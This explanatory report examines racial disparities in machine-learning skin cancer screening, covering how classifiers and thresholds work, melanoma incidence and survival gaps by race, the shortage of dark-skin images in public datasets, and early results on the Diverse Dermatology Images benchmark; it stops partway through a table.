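# Racial Disparities in Machine-Learning Skin Cancer Screening

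## How does automated skin cancer screening work, and what racial inequalities exist without it?

Skin cancer is the most common cancer in the United States and one of the few visible to the naked eye, which makes it well suited to machine learning. A program can learn patterns from thousands of pictures of moles and other skin lesions, then use them to estimate how likely a lesion in a new picture is to be cancerous. In 2018, researchers warned that such programs, trained mostly on pictures of light skin, could widen racial gaps in diagnosis. They based this warning on how the programs work and on the racial inequalities that already exist in skin cancer outcomes.

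### The three cancers and the usual route to a diagnosis

Three cancers account for nearly all skin cancer cases. Basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma start in keratinocytes, the cells that make up most of the skin's outer layer. Melanoma starts in melanocytes, the cells that produce pigment. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) estimates that US doctors diagnose more than 5 million basal and squamous cell carcinomas a year, but the true number is unknown because doctors do not have to report them to cancer registries. Minor surgery or freezing cures most of them. Invasive melanoma makes up only about 1 percent of skin cancers but causes most skin cancer deaths, with 112,000 new cases and 8,510 deaths expected in 2026. It is also highly curable when caught early, but it is more likely than the other two to spread to other organs.

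A basal cell carcinoma may appear as a flat area or as a small, shiny, pink or red bump that bleeds after a slight injury. A squamous cell carcinoma is often a growing lump with a rough surface, or a flat reddish patch. For melanoma, doctors teach the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven color, a diameter above 6 millimeters, and evolution (change over time). Some melanomas show none of these signs.

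Diagnosis usually begins when a patient, a relative or a doctor notices a new or changing spot. A clinician asks about its history and examines it, often through a dermatoscope, a lighted handheld magnifier that shows structures beneath the skin's surface. If the lesion still looks suspicious, the clinician performs a biopsy, removing part or all of it under local anesthetic. A pathologist then examines the tissue under a microscope and makes the final diagnosis. Image-reading software tries to imitate or assist the clinician's decision about whether to biopsy, and does not replace the pathologist.

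### From picture to decision

The programs are classifiers, which assign an image to a category such as benign or malignant. Some work on clinical images, which are ordinary photographs of the skin, and others on dermoscopic images, which are taken through a dermatoscope. Most are artificial neural networks. A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers that give the color of each point. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, each working on the results of the one before, until the last layer produces a single score between 0 and 1. The arithmetic contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights.

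Training sets those weights. Developers collect labeled images, ideally with labels based on biopsies, and run them through the network. When the score disagrees with the label, an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over the whole collection many times, then test the finished network on images they held back. They don't write rules about features such as ragged borders. The network relies on whatever patterns separated cancers from harmless lesions in its training images, so the choice of images matters a great deal. Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said at a 2021 meeting covered by The Hospitalist that a network cannot learn what disease looks like on kinds of skin missing from its training images.

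To turn a classifier's scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the program calls a lesion suspicious. Suppose a classifier scores ten lesions, four of them cancers. The cancers receive 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the harmless lesions receive 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.55, the program flags three of the four cancers, so its sensitivity, the share of cancers that it flags, is 75 percent. It clears five of the six harmless lesions, so its specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it clears, is 83 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises sensitivity to 100 percent but reduces specificity to 50 percent.

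| Threshold | Cancers flagged | Harmless lesions cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 100% | 50% |

The lower threshold catches every cancer but produces more false alarms. Calculation can't determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with an unnecessary biopsy.

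Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) because it does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen harmless lesion. The ten lesions above form 24 such pairs, and the cancer has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. A program with a high AUROC can still miss many cancers in use if its threshold is too high. And if it tends to give cancers lower scores on dark skin, a threshold that works well for light skin will miss more cancers on dark skin.

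A 2017 study by Andre Esteva and colleagues, which brought the field wide attention, compared a neural network with more than 20 dermatologists. Adamson reproduces the results in *Health Disparities in Skin Cancer Prevention in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation published by the Food and Drug Administration. The network reached an AUROC of 0.96 on 135 images of carcinomas and harmless lesions, 0.94 on 130 clinical images in the melanoma test, and 0.91 on 111 dermoscopic images. Esteva and colleagues concluded that it performed at the level of a dermatologist. However, the comparison used only images, while a dermatologist in a clinic can also touch the lesion, ask how long it has been there and examine the rest of the skin.

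### Screening, triage and diagnostic aid

People use the word "screening" loosely for any software that assesses skin lesions, but the same classifier can do different jobs. Strictly, screening means testing people who have no complaint, for instance by photographing the moles of everyone who visits a pharmacy. Very few of these lesions will be cancers. People whom the program clears may have no reason to see a doctor, so any cancer it misses may go unnoticed.

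Triage software is used later, after a general practitioner has found a lesion worrying enough to refer. It sorts referred patients into those who need a specialist soon and those who can wait or go home. Cancer is more common among referred lesions, and a clinician can review the ones the software clears, which is called a second read. When the software serves as a diagnostic aid, the clinician examines the patient and treats the score as one more piece of evidence. The clinician can overrule the score, but a confident wrong score may also lead a doctor to abandon a correct judgment.

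These differences affect how much harm an error does and which threshold makes sense. They also mean that a figure from one setting may not apply in another. Where cancer is rare, even an accurate program will raise mostly false alarms, especially in groups that rarely get skin cancer.

### Incidence by racial group

Most of what is known about unequal outcomes comes from US cancer registries, which record patients' race and ethnicity but not their skin tone. Race is a social category, which Saka, Giaquinto and colleagues (2025) use in *Cancer statistics for African American and Black people, 2025* because it tracks the effects of systemic racism on health and, to some degree, genetic ancestry. In US statistics, ethnicity mainly means whether a person is Hispanic, and Hispanic people may be of any race. Skin tone is a physical property that varies widely within each of these groups. Studies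 of image classifiers usually sort pictures by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale from very light (I) to deeply pigmented (VI). Dermatologists devised the scale to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and it is an imperfect measure of color.

Researchers often use race and skin type interchangeably. Adamson's slides, for example, cite rates by racial group to support the claim that skin cancer is much rarer in "darker skin types." This is reasonable as a broad generalization, but a registry figure for Black Americans does not measure the rate among people with skin types V and VI.

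Those slides, drawing on a 2006 review, give about 1 melanoma a year per 100,000 Black people and 37 per 100,000 non-Hispanic White people. Saka and colleagues found a similar gap for 2017 to 2021, with 1.1 new cases per 100,000 Black men and 38.1 per 100,000 White men. Among women, the rates were 0.9 and 25.9. The American Cancer Society puts the lifetime risk of melanoma at about 1 in 33 for White people, 1 in 200 for Hispanic people and 1 in 1,000 for Black people. *Geographic and population disparities in cutaneous melanoma in the United States* reports that the relative gap between Black and White people is widest at ages 20 to 29 and narrows later in life.

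*Trends in Melanoma Incidence, Prevalence, Stage at Diagnosis, and Survival* (Okobi, Abreo and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for all five groups that US registries use. It reports relative survival, which compares patients with similar people in the general population and so leaves out deaths from other causes.

| Group | New melanomas per 100,000 people, 2021 | Five-year relative survival |
|---|---|---|
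| White, non-Hispanic | 30.2 | 93.2% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 8.8 | 91.9% |
| Hispanic | 4.9 | 84.7% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 1.2 | 78.5% |
| Black, non-Hispanic | 0.9 | 67.6% |

The order is the same in both columns: the rarer melanoma is in a group, the fewer of its patients survive.

Figures for the two carcinomas are much less reliable because registries do not collect them. The 2006 review in Adamson's slides gives 1 to 2 basal cell carcinomas per 100,000 Black people, compared with 1,500 to 2,000 per 100,000 non-Hispanic White people. For squamous cell carcinoma, it gives 3 per 100,000 versus 1,000 to 1,500. By these figures, squamous cell carcinoma is the more common of the two in Black people, while basal cell carcinoma is more common in White people.

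### Later diagnosis and lower survival

A cancer's stage describes how far it has spread, and survival from melanoma depends heavily on it. In SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the National Cancer Institute's registry program, five-year survival is 100 percent for localized melanoma, 76 percent once it has reached nearby lymph nodes, and 34 percent once it has spread to distant organs.

Doctors diagnose melanoma at a later stage in Black patients than in White patients. Culp and Lunsford (2019), in *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans*, analyzed registry data covering the whole US population from 2011 to 2015. At diagnosis, 55 percent of Black patients had localized melanoma, against 78 percent of White patients. The cancer had spread to distant organs in 16 percent of Black patients and 5 percent of White patients. *Precision Oncology in Melanoma* reports similar rates of distant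 spread for 2016 to 2020, at 16.9 percent for Black patients and 4.8 percent for White patients. American Indian and Alaska Native patients are also diagnosed late. The review *Disparities in Cutaneous Melanoma Diagnosis and Survival* cites a registry analysis in which 23.9 percent of them had regional or distant disease, against 12.1 percent of the comparison group.

Five-year melanoma survival is also lower for Black patients, at 70 percent compared with 95 percent for White patients, according to the American Cancer Society's 2026 figures. A 2025 fact sheet from the society lists melanoma among the cancers with the largest Black–White survival gaps. But all of the figures for Black patients are based on few cases. Culp and Lunsford counted 1,795 in five years, or 359 a year nationwide.

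Later diagnosis does not account for the whole survival gap. Culp and Lunsford also compared survival within each stage. It was 85.8 percent in Black patients and 97.5 percent in White patients for localized melanoma, 52.8 and 63.8 percent for regional disease, and 19.0 and 19.8 percent for distant disease. By a rough calculation from their figures, if Black patients had the same mix of stages as White patients but kept their own survival at each stage, their overall survival would rise from about 66 percent to about 78 percent, compared with 90 percent for White patients. Earlier detection alone might therefore close around half of the gap. The rest could reflect more dangerous types of tumor, thicker tumors within the same stage, or worse treatment.

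Survival percentages can also mislead. If doctors examine White patients' skin more often, they will find more slow-growing melanomas that would never have killed anyone, and each of these raises the survival rate. Saka and colleagues describe this problem for breast and prostate cancer, and there is no obvious reason why melanoma would be different. Overdiagnosis does not distort death rates in the same way. Between 2018 and 2022, melanoma killed 0.4 Black men and 3.8 White men per 100,000 each year, and 0.3 Black women and 1.7 White women. Black people are therefore less likely to die of melanoma than White people, but the gap in deaths is far smaller than the gap in new cases. Black men develop melanoma at roughly a thirtieth of the rate of White men but die of it at about a tenth of the rate. There is roughly one death for every three diagnoses among Black people, and one for every ten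 to fifteen among White people. Overdiagnosis may inflate the number of White diagnoses in this comparison too, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference, since Black patients are much more likely to have distant disease at diagnosis.

### Why diagnosis comes late

Several explanations have support, and they overlap. Registry data cannot separate them well enough to rank them.

Acral melanoma develops on the palms, the soles or under the nails, where patients and doctors seldom look. Culp and Lunsford found that it was about equally rare in Black and White people, at 0.2 cases per 100,000. Because sun-related melanoma is much less common in Black people, however, acral melanoma made up 46 percent of their cases with a recorded type, against 2 percent in White people. Estimates of the share in Black patients vary, but all are far higher than the share in White patients. Nearly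 two thirds of the Black patients' tumors in Culp and Lunsford's data had no specific type on record, and including these in the total lowers the share to 17 percent. *Clinical Characteristics and Special Considerations in the Management of Rare Melanoma Subtypes* gives 33 to 36 percent, and *Acral Melanoma in Skin of Color* gives 55 to 65 percent for patients of color as a whole.

Acral melanoma is easy to mistake for something else because it often resembles a bruise and may lack the familiar ABCD signs. Nodular melanoma may also lack these signs, as it tends to be round, symmetrical and a single color. Among Black patients, five-year survival was 66 percent for acral melanoma and 57 percent for nodular melanoma, compared with 91 percent for superficial spreading melanoma, the most common type in White people.

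Access to care is another explanation. Saka and colleagues note that 8 percent of Black people in the United States had no health insurance in 2023, compared with 5 percent of White people, and that 18 percent lived below the poverty line, compared with 8 percent. They report that, for cancer in general, health systems with equal access reduce but do not eliminate racial gaps in treatment and outcomes. *Association Between Area Deprivation Index and Melanoma Stage at Presentation* gives more direct evidence on melanoma, from 941 patients at an Alabama health system. People from the least deprived areas made up 36 percent of those diagnosed early and 12 percent of those diagnosed late. The study supports the idea that poverty delays diagnosis, but it cannot show how much of the racial gap poverty explains because 93 percent of the patients were non-Hispanic White.

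Low awareness among both patients and doctors contributes to these inequalities. Many Black people consider themselves at low risk of skin cancer, and on average they are right. Public campaigns mostly warn about the sun, which is useful advice for anyone who burns, including the roughly 13 percent of Black people who reported a sunburn in the previous year. But ultraviolet light does not appear to cause acral melanoma, so a person who follows that advice carefully may still never think to check the soles of their feet. Adamson has suggested that doctors do not suspect melanoma in Black patients soon enough because they seldom see it.

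Susan Swetter, who directs the pigmented lesion and melanoma program at Stanford, told The Hospitalist that the dermoscopic signs separating harmless from malignant pigmented lesions differ between Black patients and patients with lighter skin. A doctor who learned those signs on light skin may therefore misread a lesion on dark skin. Culp and Lunsford recommend teaching health care providers more about acral melanoma, although their study used registry records and did not test providers' knowledge.

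## Why did researchers warn of wider gaps, and how much dark skin was in the images?

Two researchers raised the warning in August 2018, eighteen months after Andre Esteva and colleagues showed that a neural network could match dermatologists at reading pictures of skin lesions. Without disputing that result, they asked whose skin was in the images used to train these networks, and what would happen when doctors and patients began to rely on the networks.

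### The 2017 study and an objection to it

Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, started with a network already trained to sort 1.28 million everyday photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They retrained it on pictures of skin disease from Stanford's hospital and 18 online repositories assembled by clinicians. The collection had 129,450 pictures, of which they held back 1,942 with biopsy results for the final tests. An algorithm divided the collection's 2,032 diseases into 757 narrow classes, each with fewer than 1,000 pictures, and the network learned to give a probability for each class. The researchers added up the probabilities of all the melanoma classes to get the chance that a lesion was a melanoma. Training on narrow classes instead of a few broad categories raised accuracy from 69.4 to 72.1 percent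 when the task was to sort pictures into benign growths, malignant growths and conditions that are not growths. Two dermatologists scored about 66 percent on a sample of the same pictures.

For the main comparison, a larger group of dermatologists looked at lesions with known biopsy results and decided whether to biopsy or treat each one or to reassure the patient. Most did worse than the network. The tests were small, though, and the one that used ordinary photographs of moles and melanomas had only 33 melanomas. Esteva and colleagues did not report the patients' skin types. If those 33 people had been a random sample of Americans with melanoma, probably none of them would have been Black.

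The researchers hoped for much wider use of their network than they had tested. They expected 6.3 billion smartphone subscriptions by 2021 and wrote that phones running such a network could provide "low-cost universal access to vital diagnostic care." They also called for research in real clinics, across the full range of lesions that doctors see.

In his slides for the Food and Drug Administration, Adamson objects that the study lacked diversity in skin types and excluded acral lesions, which he describes as most melanomas in darker skin. The first objection is fair. The second goes too far, because Esteva and colleagues list acrolentiginous melanoma, the main form of acral melanoma, among their training classes, so the network must have learned from at least some examples. It is also doubtful that acral lesions are most melanomas in darker skin, because estimates of their share vary widely.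 But Esteva and colleagues did not test the network separately on acral melanoma or on dark skin, so their results can't show how well it would do on either. Susan Swetter, a coauthor of the study, later told The Hospitalist that nobody had yet adequately evaluated these algorithms in people of color, especially Black patients.

### The 2018 article and the death behind it

Adamson and Smith (2018) set out the warning in *Machine Learning and Health Care Disparities in Dermatology*, a two-page article in JAMA Dermatology. Adamson was then at the University of North Carolina. Avery Smith was a software engineer in Baltimore with a personal reason to think about melanoma in Black patients.

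His wife, LaToya Smith, was a podiatrist. In 2010, while doing her hair, she found a raised mole at the base of one of her locs. According to Solutions Journalism, she had a biopsy the same day, and two weeks later the result showed a stage 2A melanoma. She died on December 9, 2011, at 29. *AI-Driven Dermatology Could Leave Dark-Skinned Patients Behind* (Lashbrook, 2018), an Atlantic article reposted by HDNewsPlus (2018), quotes Smith as saying that when he came across machine-learning software for skin lesions, one of his first thoughts was how it would perform on Black people. Adamson's interest in melanoma grew after he met Smith, according to Gone Trending's *Meet the researcher shining a light on the "white lens" of medical AI*.

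She had the melanoma biopsied on the day she found it, and it was stage 2A, meaning it had not visibly spread beyond the skin, so her death is not an obvious case of late detection. Her case doesn't show software failing either. Her death looks more like the part of the survival gap that remains when Black and White patients are diagnosed at the same stage, which better image reading would not necessarily close.

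Adamson and Smith accepted that machine learning could help dermatologists and improve care, but they worried about the data. Their main example was the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a free public collection of pictures of pigmented lesions. As MobiHealthNews reported, they noted that its pictures came mainly from the United States, Europe and Australia. Technical.ly's *Baltimore software developer calls for more inclusive data in machine learning* (2018) quotes their warning that an algorithm, however advanced, "may underperform on images of lesions in skin of color." They compared the problem to the shortage of minority patients in clinical trials and in studies of the human genome.

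The researchers also argued that the shortage of images of dark skin matters even though melanoma is rare in these patients, because they should not be excluded from the benefits of early detection.

### Four claims in a chain

The article is short and cautiously worded, with "may" and "could" at the important points, but its argument has four steps, each of which depends on the one before.

1. The images are mostly of light skin. The rest of this section tests this claim.

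2. Accuracy is therefore lower on darker skin. Smith's explanation to Technical.ly was that a program learns from the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and from where on the body moles tend to appear, and that both differ in darker-skinned patients. Adamson's precedent was facial recognition. He cited work by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which systems failed on 1 percent of White men and 35 percent of women with skin of color. The analogy is suggestive, but recognizing a face is a different task from judging a lesion. When Esteva and colleagues mapped which parts of nine pictures had most influence on their network, the lesions themselves mattered far more than the healthy skin around them. "Do the systems detect cancer less well on darker skin?" takes up the measurements, and "Why does accuracy fall on darker skin?" takes up the causes.

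3. Doctors and patients will use the tools on darker-skinned people. Esteva and colleagues' talk of universal access on phones made this a reasonable expectation in 2018. "What do regulators and health services require of tools already in use?" covers what has reached patients, and under what conditions.

4. Those patients will then fall further behind. This could happen in two ways. A tool might harm darker-skinned patients by clearing their cancers, or by sending them for biopsies they don't need. Or it might simply help light-skinned patients more. Smith had the second possibility in mind when he told Lashbrook that training on White skin brings progress to the group that already survives most often. "Would a less accurate tool widen racial gaps in diagnosis and survival?" tests this claim.

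Any step in this reasoning could be wrong. A network might learn enough from a small number of dark-skin pictures. Clinics might not use a poorly tested tool on the patients it suits least. And a tool that is less accurate on dark skin might still be better than no specialist at all. Carlos Charles, a New York dermatologist who mostly treats patients with darker skin, told Lashbrook he thought the technology was far from ready, but that together with telemedicine it could one day reach people who can't get to a dermatologist.

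### What the public collections contain

When Adamson and Smith wrote, nobody had counted how many of the images showed dark skin, so they inferred the mix of skin tones from the countries that supplied the images. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) did the first systematic count in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*. They searched the medical literature and the web for every public collection that included images of skin cancer, then examined the images and the information attached to them. They found 21 collections that anyone could download, containing 106,950 images. About three quarters of the images came from the ISIC archive or ISIC's competitions for algorithm developers.

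Most images came with the patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion. Very few came with anything about skin color or ethnicity.

| Information attached | Images | Share of 106,950 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 82,848 | 77.5% |
| Age | 81,662 | 76.4% |
| Body site | 79,561 | 74.4% |
| Fitzpatrick skin type | 2,236 | 2.1% |
| Ethnicity | 1,415 | 1.3% |

Another collection of 200 images reported skin type only for its patients as a group, all of whom had type II or III. With these included, skin type was known for 2,436 images, of which ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI. Ethnicity was known for 1,585 images, including those from one collection that described its patients only as a group, and none came from a patient of African, Afro-Caribbean or South Asian background.

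Of the 2,436 images with known skin types, 11 showed darker skin, which is less than half a percent. That figure can't be extended to the other 104,000 or so images, because the 2,436 all came from three collections, two Portuguese and one Brazilian, and may not resemble pictures from clinics in New York or Sydney. Geography gives some independent evidence that darker skin was rare. Of the 14 collections that stated where their images came from, 11 drew only on Europe, North America and Oceania, and none came from Africa. Wen and colleagues concluded that darker skin was massively underrepresented, and both kinds of evidence make that very likely, though the exact share is unknown.

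The collections also had only 873 images of squamous cell carcinoma, compared with 6,861 of basal cell carcinoma and 6,802 of melanoma. A classifier trained on them would have had the fewest examples of the skin cancer that Black patients seem most likely to get.

More than 63,000 further images were in collections that researchers could use only after paying or getting approval from an institution or ethics committee. About 94 percent of those images were South Korean, so East Asian patients were much less scarce in medical photography than the free collections suggest. There is no sign that the restricted collections made up for the lack of type V and VI skin.

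Some shortage of images of dark skin is to be expected, because few melanoma patients are Black. Timo Buhl, a dermatologist in Göttingen who helped to run another widely reported contest between a network and dermatologists, told Lashbrook that most of its images showed White people because most of his clinic's patients were White. Black patients account for well under 1 percent of American melanomas, so a collection of 6,802 melanoma images that mirrored the country's melanoma patients would include fewer than 70 from Black patients. That is far too few to train a network well, and barely enough to test one. Reflecting the patients who turn up is therefore a weak defense of a collection, because a network needs a certain number of examples, whatever their share of the whole.

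### What developers reported about their data

Wen and colleagues studied the image collections. In *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets* (2021), Daneshjou, Mary Smith and colleagues instead reviewed 70 studies from 2015 to 2020 in which developers had built or tested a neural network on pictures of skin disease. Only 14 gave any information about the patients' race or ethnicity, and only seven gave any about skin type. Four of those seven had no images of type V or VI skin. Another combined types IV to VI into one group, so readers can't tell whether it included any very dark skin.

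Twenty-eight of the 70 studies in the review used images from the ISIC archive, while the next most popular public collection appeared in five. Any shortage of dark skin in ISIC therefore affects a large part of the field. But roughly three quarters of the approximately 1.07 million images across the studies were private, and most of the studies that used private images did not describe the patients' skin tone or race. The claim that networks learn mostly from light skin is well supported for public data but is largely an extrapolation for private data, which companies are more likely to use for their products.

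Google's system for recognizing skin diseases is an exception, because its developers published the skin types in their private data. Adamson reproduces their 2020 table in his slides. The percentages below are calculated from the counts; the slide gives 10.2 percent for unknown skin types in the development data, which does not match the numbers beside it.

| Fitzpatrick skin type | Development data | Share | Test data | Share |
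|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 46 | 0.3% | 9 | 0.2% |
| II | 2,807 | 17.4% | 383 | 10.2% |
| III | 6,641 | 41.2% | 2,412 | 64.2% |
| IV | 5,040 | 31.3% | 724 | 19.3% |
| V | 510 | 3.2% | 101 | 2.7% |
| VI | 46 | 0.3% | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Unknown | 1,024 | 6.4% | 126 | 3.4% |

These data covered skin diseases in general, not only cancer. Whether they count as diverse depends on which skin types count as dark. Types IV to VI make up more than a third of the development data, a much larger share than in any of the public collections, but nearly all of that is type IV. Daneshjou and colleagues cite one survey that put 3.6 percent of Americans in type V and 9 percent in type VI, and they suspect that it undercounted both. The share of type V in Google's data is close to the survey's estimate, but the share of type VI is about a thirtieth of it. The test data had only one type VI image, too few to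 measure how well the system worked on the darkest skin. Type I, the palest skin, was just as rare in the development data, so clinic patients can be unrepresentative at both ends of the scale.

### Estimating skin color from the pictures themselves

ISIC does not record skin type, so some researchers have tried to estimate skin tone from the images. Morales-Forero, Jaime and colleagues (2024), in *An insight into racial bias in dermoscopy repositories*, did this for HAM10000, a set of 10,015 dermoscopic images from Austria and Australia that many developers use for training. They sampled four small squares near the corners of each image, where the lesion seldom reaches. They took the median color, corrected it slightly for differences between cameras, and ranked the images from darkest to lightest. Five dermatologists checked the sampling on a random tenth of the images. Fewer than 5 percent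 of the images in the full set seemed to show dark skin, and more than 90 percent showed fair skin.

The researchers estimated that their method may have measured a shadow, the dark rim of the lens or the lesion itself instead of skin in about 4.9 percent of images. That is as large as the share of dark skin it found, so the true share could be close to zero. Such errors may explain why melanomas had the highest concentration of dark pixels of any lesion type, although melanoma is far rarer in dark skin than in light. It is more likely that large, dark tumors spread into the sampled corners than that a disproportionate number of melanoma patients had dark skin. The bright light of a dermatoscope also changes how skin looks, which adds further error.

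Morales-Forero and colleagues also found gaps in the labels. HAM10000 has a single category for melanoma, so its labels don't show how many of those tumors are acral. Its documentation nevertheless describes the images as coming from diverse populations and covering all the important kinds of pigmented lesion.

Two papers from 2026 measured skin tone in ISIC images with the individual typology angle, which is calculated from the lightness and yellowness of the skin in a picture. A smaller angle means darker skin. In *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer Classification*, Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026) put more than 70 percent of 17,728 images in the light range and 1,407, just under 8 percent, in the dark range, which they treated as types V and VI. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reported that one set of ISIC images contained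 no brown or dark skin.

The results differ partly because the papers used different selections of images. Differences in lighting and in how each team picked out healthy skin could matter too. A low angle also doesn't establish that skin is type V or VI, since it describes only how the skin looks in one photograph. The dark share of a collection is small by every method, but none is good enough to distinguish 1 percent from 7.

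### Missing labels and missing patients

An image collection can lack dark-skinned patients or fail to record which patients have dark skin. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the other.

Suppose a clinic in Lagos contributed 5,000 pictures with a diagnosis for each but no skin types. A classifier could learn from them, because training needs only the picture and the diagnosis, but nobody could separate test results on them by skin type. Suppose a test included 1,000 cancers, 950 on light skin and 50 on dark skin. A program that caught 90 percent of the cancers on light skin and half of those on dark skin would have an overall sensitivity of 88 percent, which seems good. Without skin type labels, no one would find that it had missed 25 of the 50 cancers on dark skin.

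If a clinic in Dublin recorded every patient's skin type, researchers could measure exactly how few dark-skinned patients it had, but the network would have no more images of dark skin to learn from.

Wen and colleagues attribute missing labels to the time, effort and approvals needed to collect them, and to the lack of an agreed standard for what a skin image collection should record. Andrew Alexis, who then directed the Skin of Color Center at Mount Sinai in New York, told Lashbrook that the reasons for the shortage of patients included too few medical professionals from marginalized communities and economic barriers to joining research. Adamson blamed haste, saying that developers had used whatever data were easiest to get.

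Dermatologists can add missing skin type labels years later from the old photographs, although Daneshjou and colleagues warn that judging skin type without knowing the lighting introduces mistakes. PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian collection in Wen and colleagues' review, had more variety than most, but Groh (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, notes that it gave skin types for only 579 of its 1,373 patients. If clinicians recorded skin type more often for some patients than others, the labeled group would misrepresent the rest.

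Missing labels also limit what anyone can say about the first step in Adamson and Smith's argument. About 98 percent of the public images have no recorded skin type, and a missing label doesn't show whether the skin is light or dark. In comments to MDedge on Wen and colleagues' review, Adamson noted that few studies reported skin tone and, separately, that most collections came from countries where darker skin types are not represented. He inferred from the data's origins, without measuring the algorithms' performance, that they probably do worse on darker skin.

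### What had changed by 2026

The image collections that developers use most contain very little dark skin. Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026), in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, examined 37 earlier reviews and identified 35 public image collections. Only three had skin tone labels, and more than 70 percent of contributors were in North America, Europe or Oceania. Wen and colleagues' smaller list of 21 collections also included only three with any skin type information. The 2026 count probably misses some recent collections because the search for reviews ended in November 2024 and reviews don't cover data released after they were written.

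ISIC still does not record skin type systematically. *DermDiff* (2025) used 57,964 images from the ISIC competitions of 2016 to 2020, which came with the patient's sex and approximate age but no skin tone. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) also describes this gap. According to *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, a review from December 2025, collections released before 2020 remained the main benchmarks in nearly all dermatology AI studies published between 2020 and 2025. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, reports that many of the free databases still contain mostly skin types I to III.

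Researchers now discuss the problem more. Among the reviews that Sollis and colleagues examined, five of the six from before 2020 included no demographic information. Of the 31 published since, ten did more than mention that more varied data would be desirable, and the other 21 mentioned only that or did not raise the subject.

More usefully, a few teams have built labeled image collections with darker skin in mind (see "Can more varied images, synthetic images or changed training close the gap?"). Before one of them, Diverse Dermatology Images, no public benchmark had biopsy-proven cancers in skin of color, according to the Melanoma Research Alliance's *Improving AI Performance for People of Color*. The collection has 656 images across all skin tones, 171 of them malignant. That is enough to begin testing whether classifiers do worse on dark skin, which Adamson and Smith could only suspect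 in 2018.

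## Do the systems detect cancer less well on darker skin?

A team at Stanford assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) and used them to test Adamson and Smith's suspicion that classifiers are less accurate on darker skin. Most later tests, including those of chatbots and phone apps, have reused the same 656 photographs, so the way the team chose them affects most of the evidence on the accuracy gap.

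### How the Stanford team built its test

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, searched Stanford's records from 2010 to 2020 for patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino and had a skin biopsy. Stanford's clinics photograph every lesion they biopsy, usually with a phone held about six inches away, so each photo came with a pathologist's diagnosis. Two dermatologists determined each patient's Fitzpatrick skin type from the visit notes, the lesion photo and, if available, a portrait.

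The team tried to match each lesion on type V or VI skin with one on type I or II skin that had the same diagnosis. Ideally, the two patients were also of the same sex, within ten years of each other in age, and had their biopsies in the same three-year period, so that the phone cameras were comparable. When no such match existed, the team accepted a similar kind of lesion so that both groups would have the same ratio of cancers to harmless lesions. Lesions on type III and IV skin found during the search formed a third, unmatched group.

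| Fitzpatrick skin type | Harmless lesions | Cancers | Cancers of a common kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 159 | 49 | 42 |
| III–IV | 167 | 74 | 65 |
| V–VI | 159 | 48 | 16 |

Three other dermatologists, with 5, 9 and 27 years of experience, rated the quality of each photograph and judged whether the lesion was cancerous. The team dropped 13 poor-quality photographs and found no significant difference in quality between the remaining light-skin and dark-skin photographs.

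They then ran three classifiers on the collection. ModelDerm is an online system trained mainly on ordinary photographs of White and Asian patients. DeepDerm is a re-creation of Esteva and colleagues' network, built from similar images. HAM 10000, which the team named after its training images, used the same methods as DeepDerm but was trained only on dermoscopic images. For each classifier, the team kept the threshold that had worked best on its original test images, as a company selling a finished product might do.

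### What the three classifiers missed

All three systems did much worse on the Stanford photographs than on their developers' own test images. The table gives their AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Classifier | Original test images | All DDI images | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
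| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The drop from the first column to the second is larger than any difference between skin types. DeepDerm did little better than chance on light skin and no better than chance on dark skin. All three classifiers had a lower AUROC on dark skin, by 0.09 to 0.15, but each estimate has a wide margin of error. For example, HAM 10000's 95 percent interval ran from 0.63 to 0.79 on light skin and from 0.48 to 0.67 on dark skin.

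The sensitivities, from the study's preprint, look far more alarming. DeepDerm flagged 69 percent of the cancers on light skin and 23 percent of those on dark skin, or about 34 of 49 against 11 of 48. ModelDerm flagged 41 percent on light skin and 12 percent on dark skin. Chance would very rarely produce differences this large. HAM 10000 classified almost everything as harmless and caught four cancers across both groups, so its sensitivity can't be used to compare the groups.

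These figures need to be read alongside the false alarms.

| Reader | Cancers flagged, types I–II | Cancers flagged, types V–VI | Harmless lesions flagged, types I–II | Harmless lesions flagged, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 41% | 12% | 25% | 11% |
| DeepDerm | 69% | 23% | 62% | 32% |
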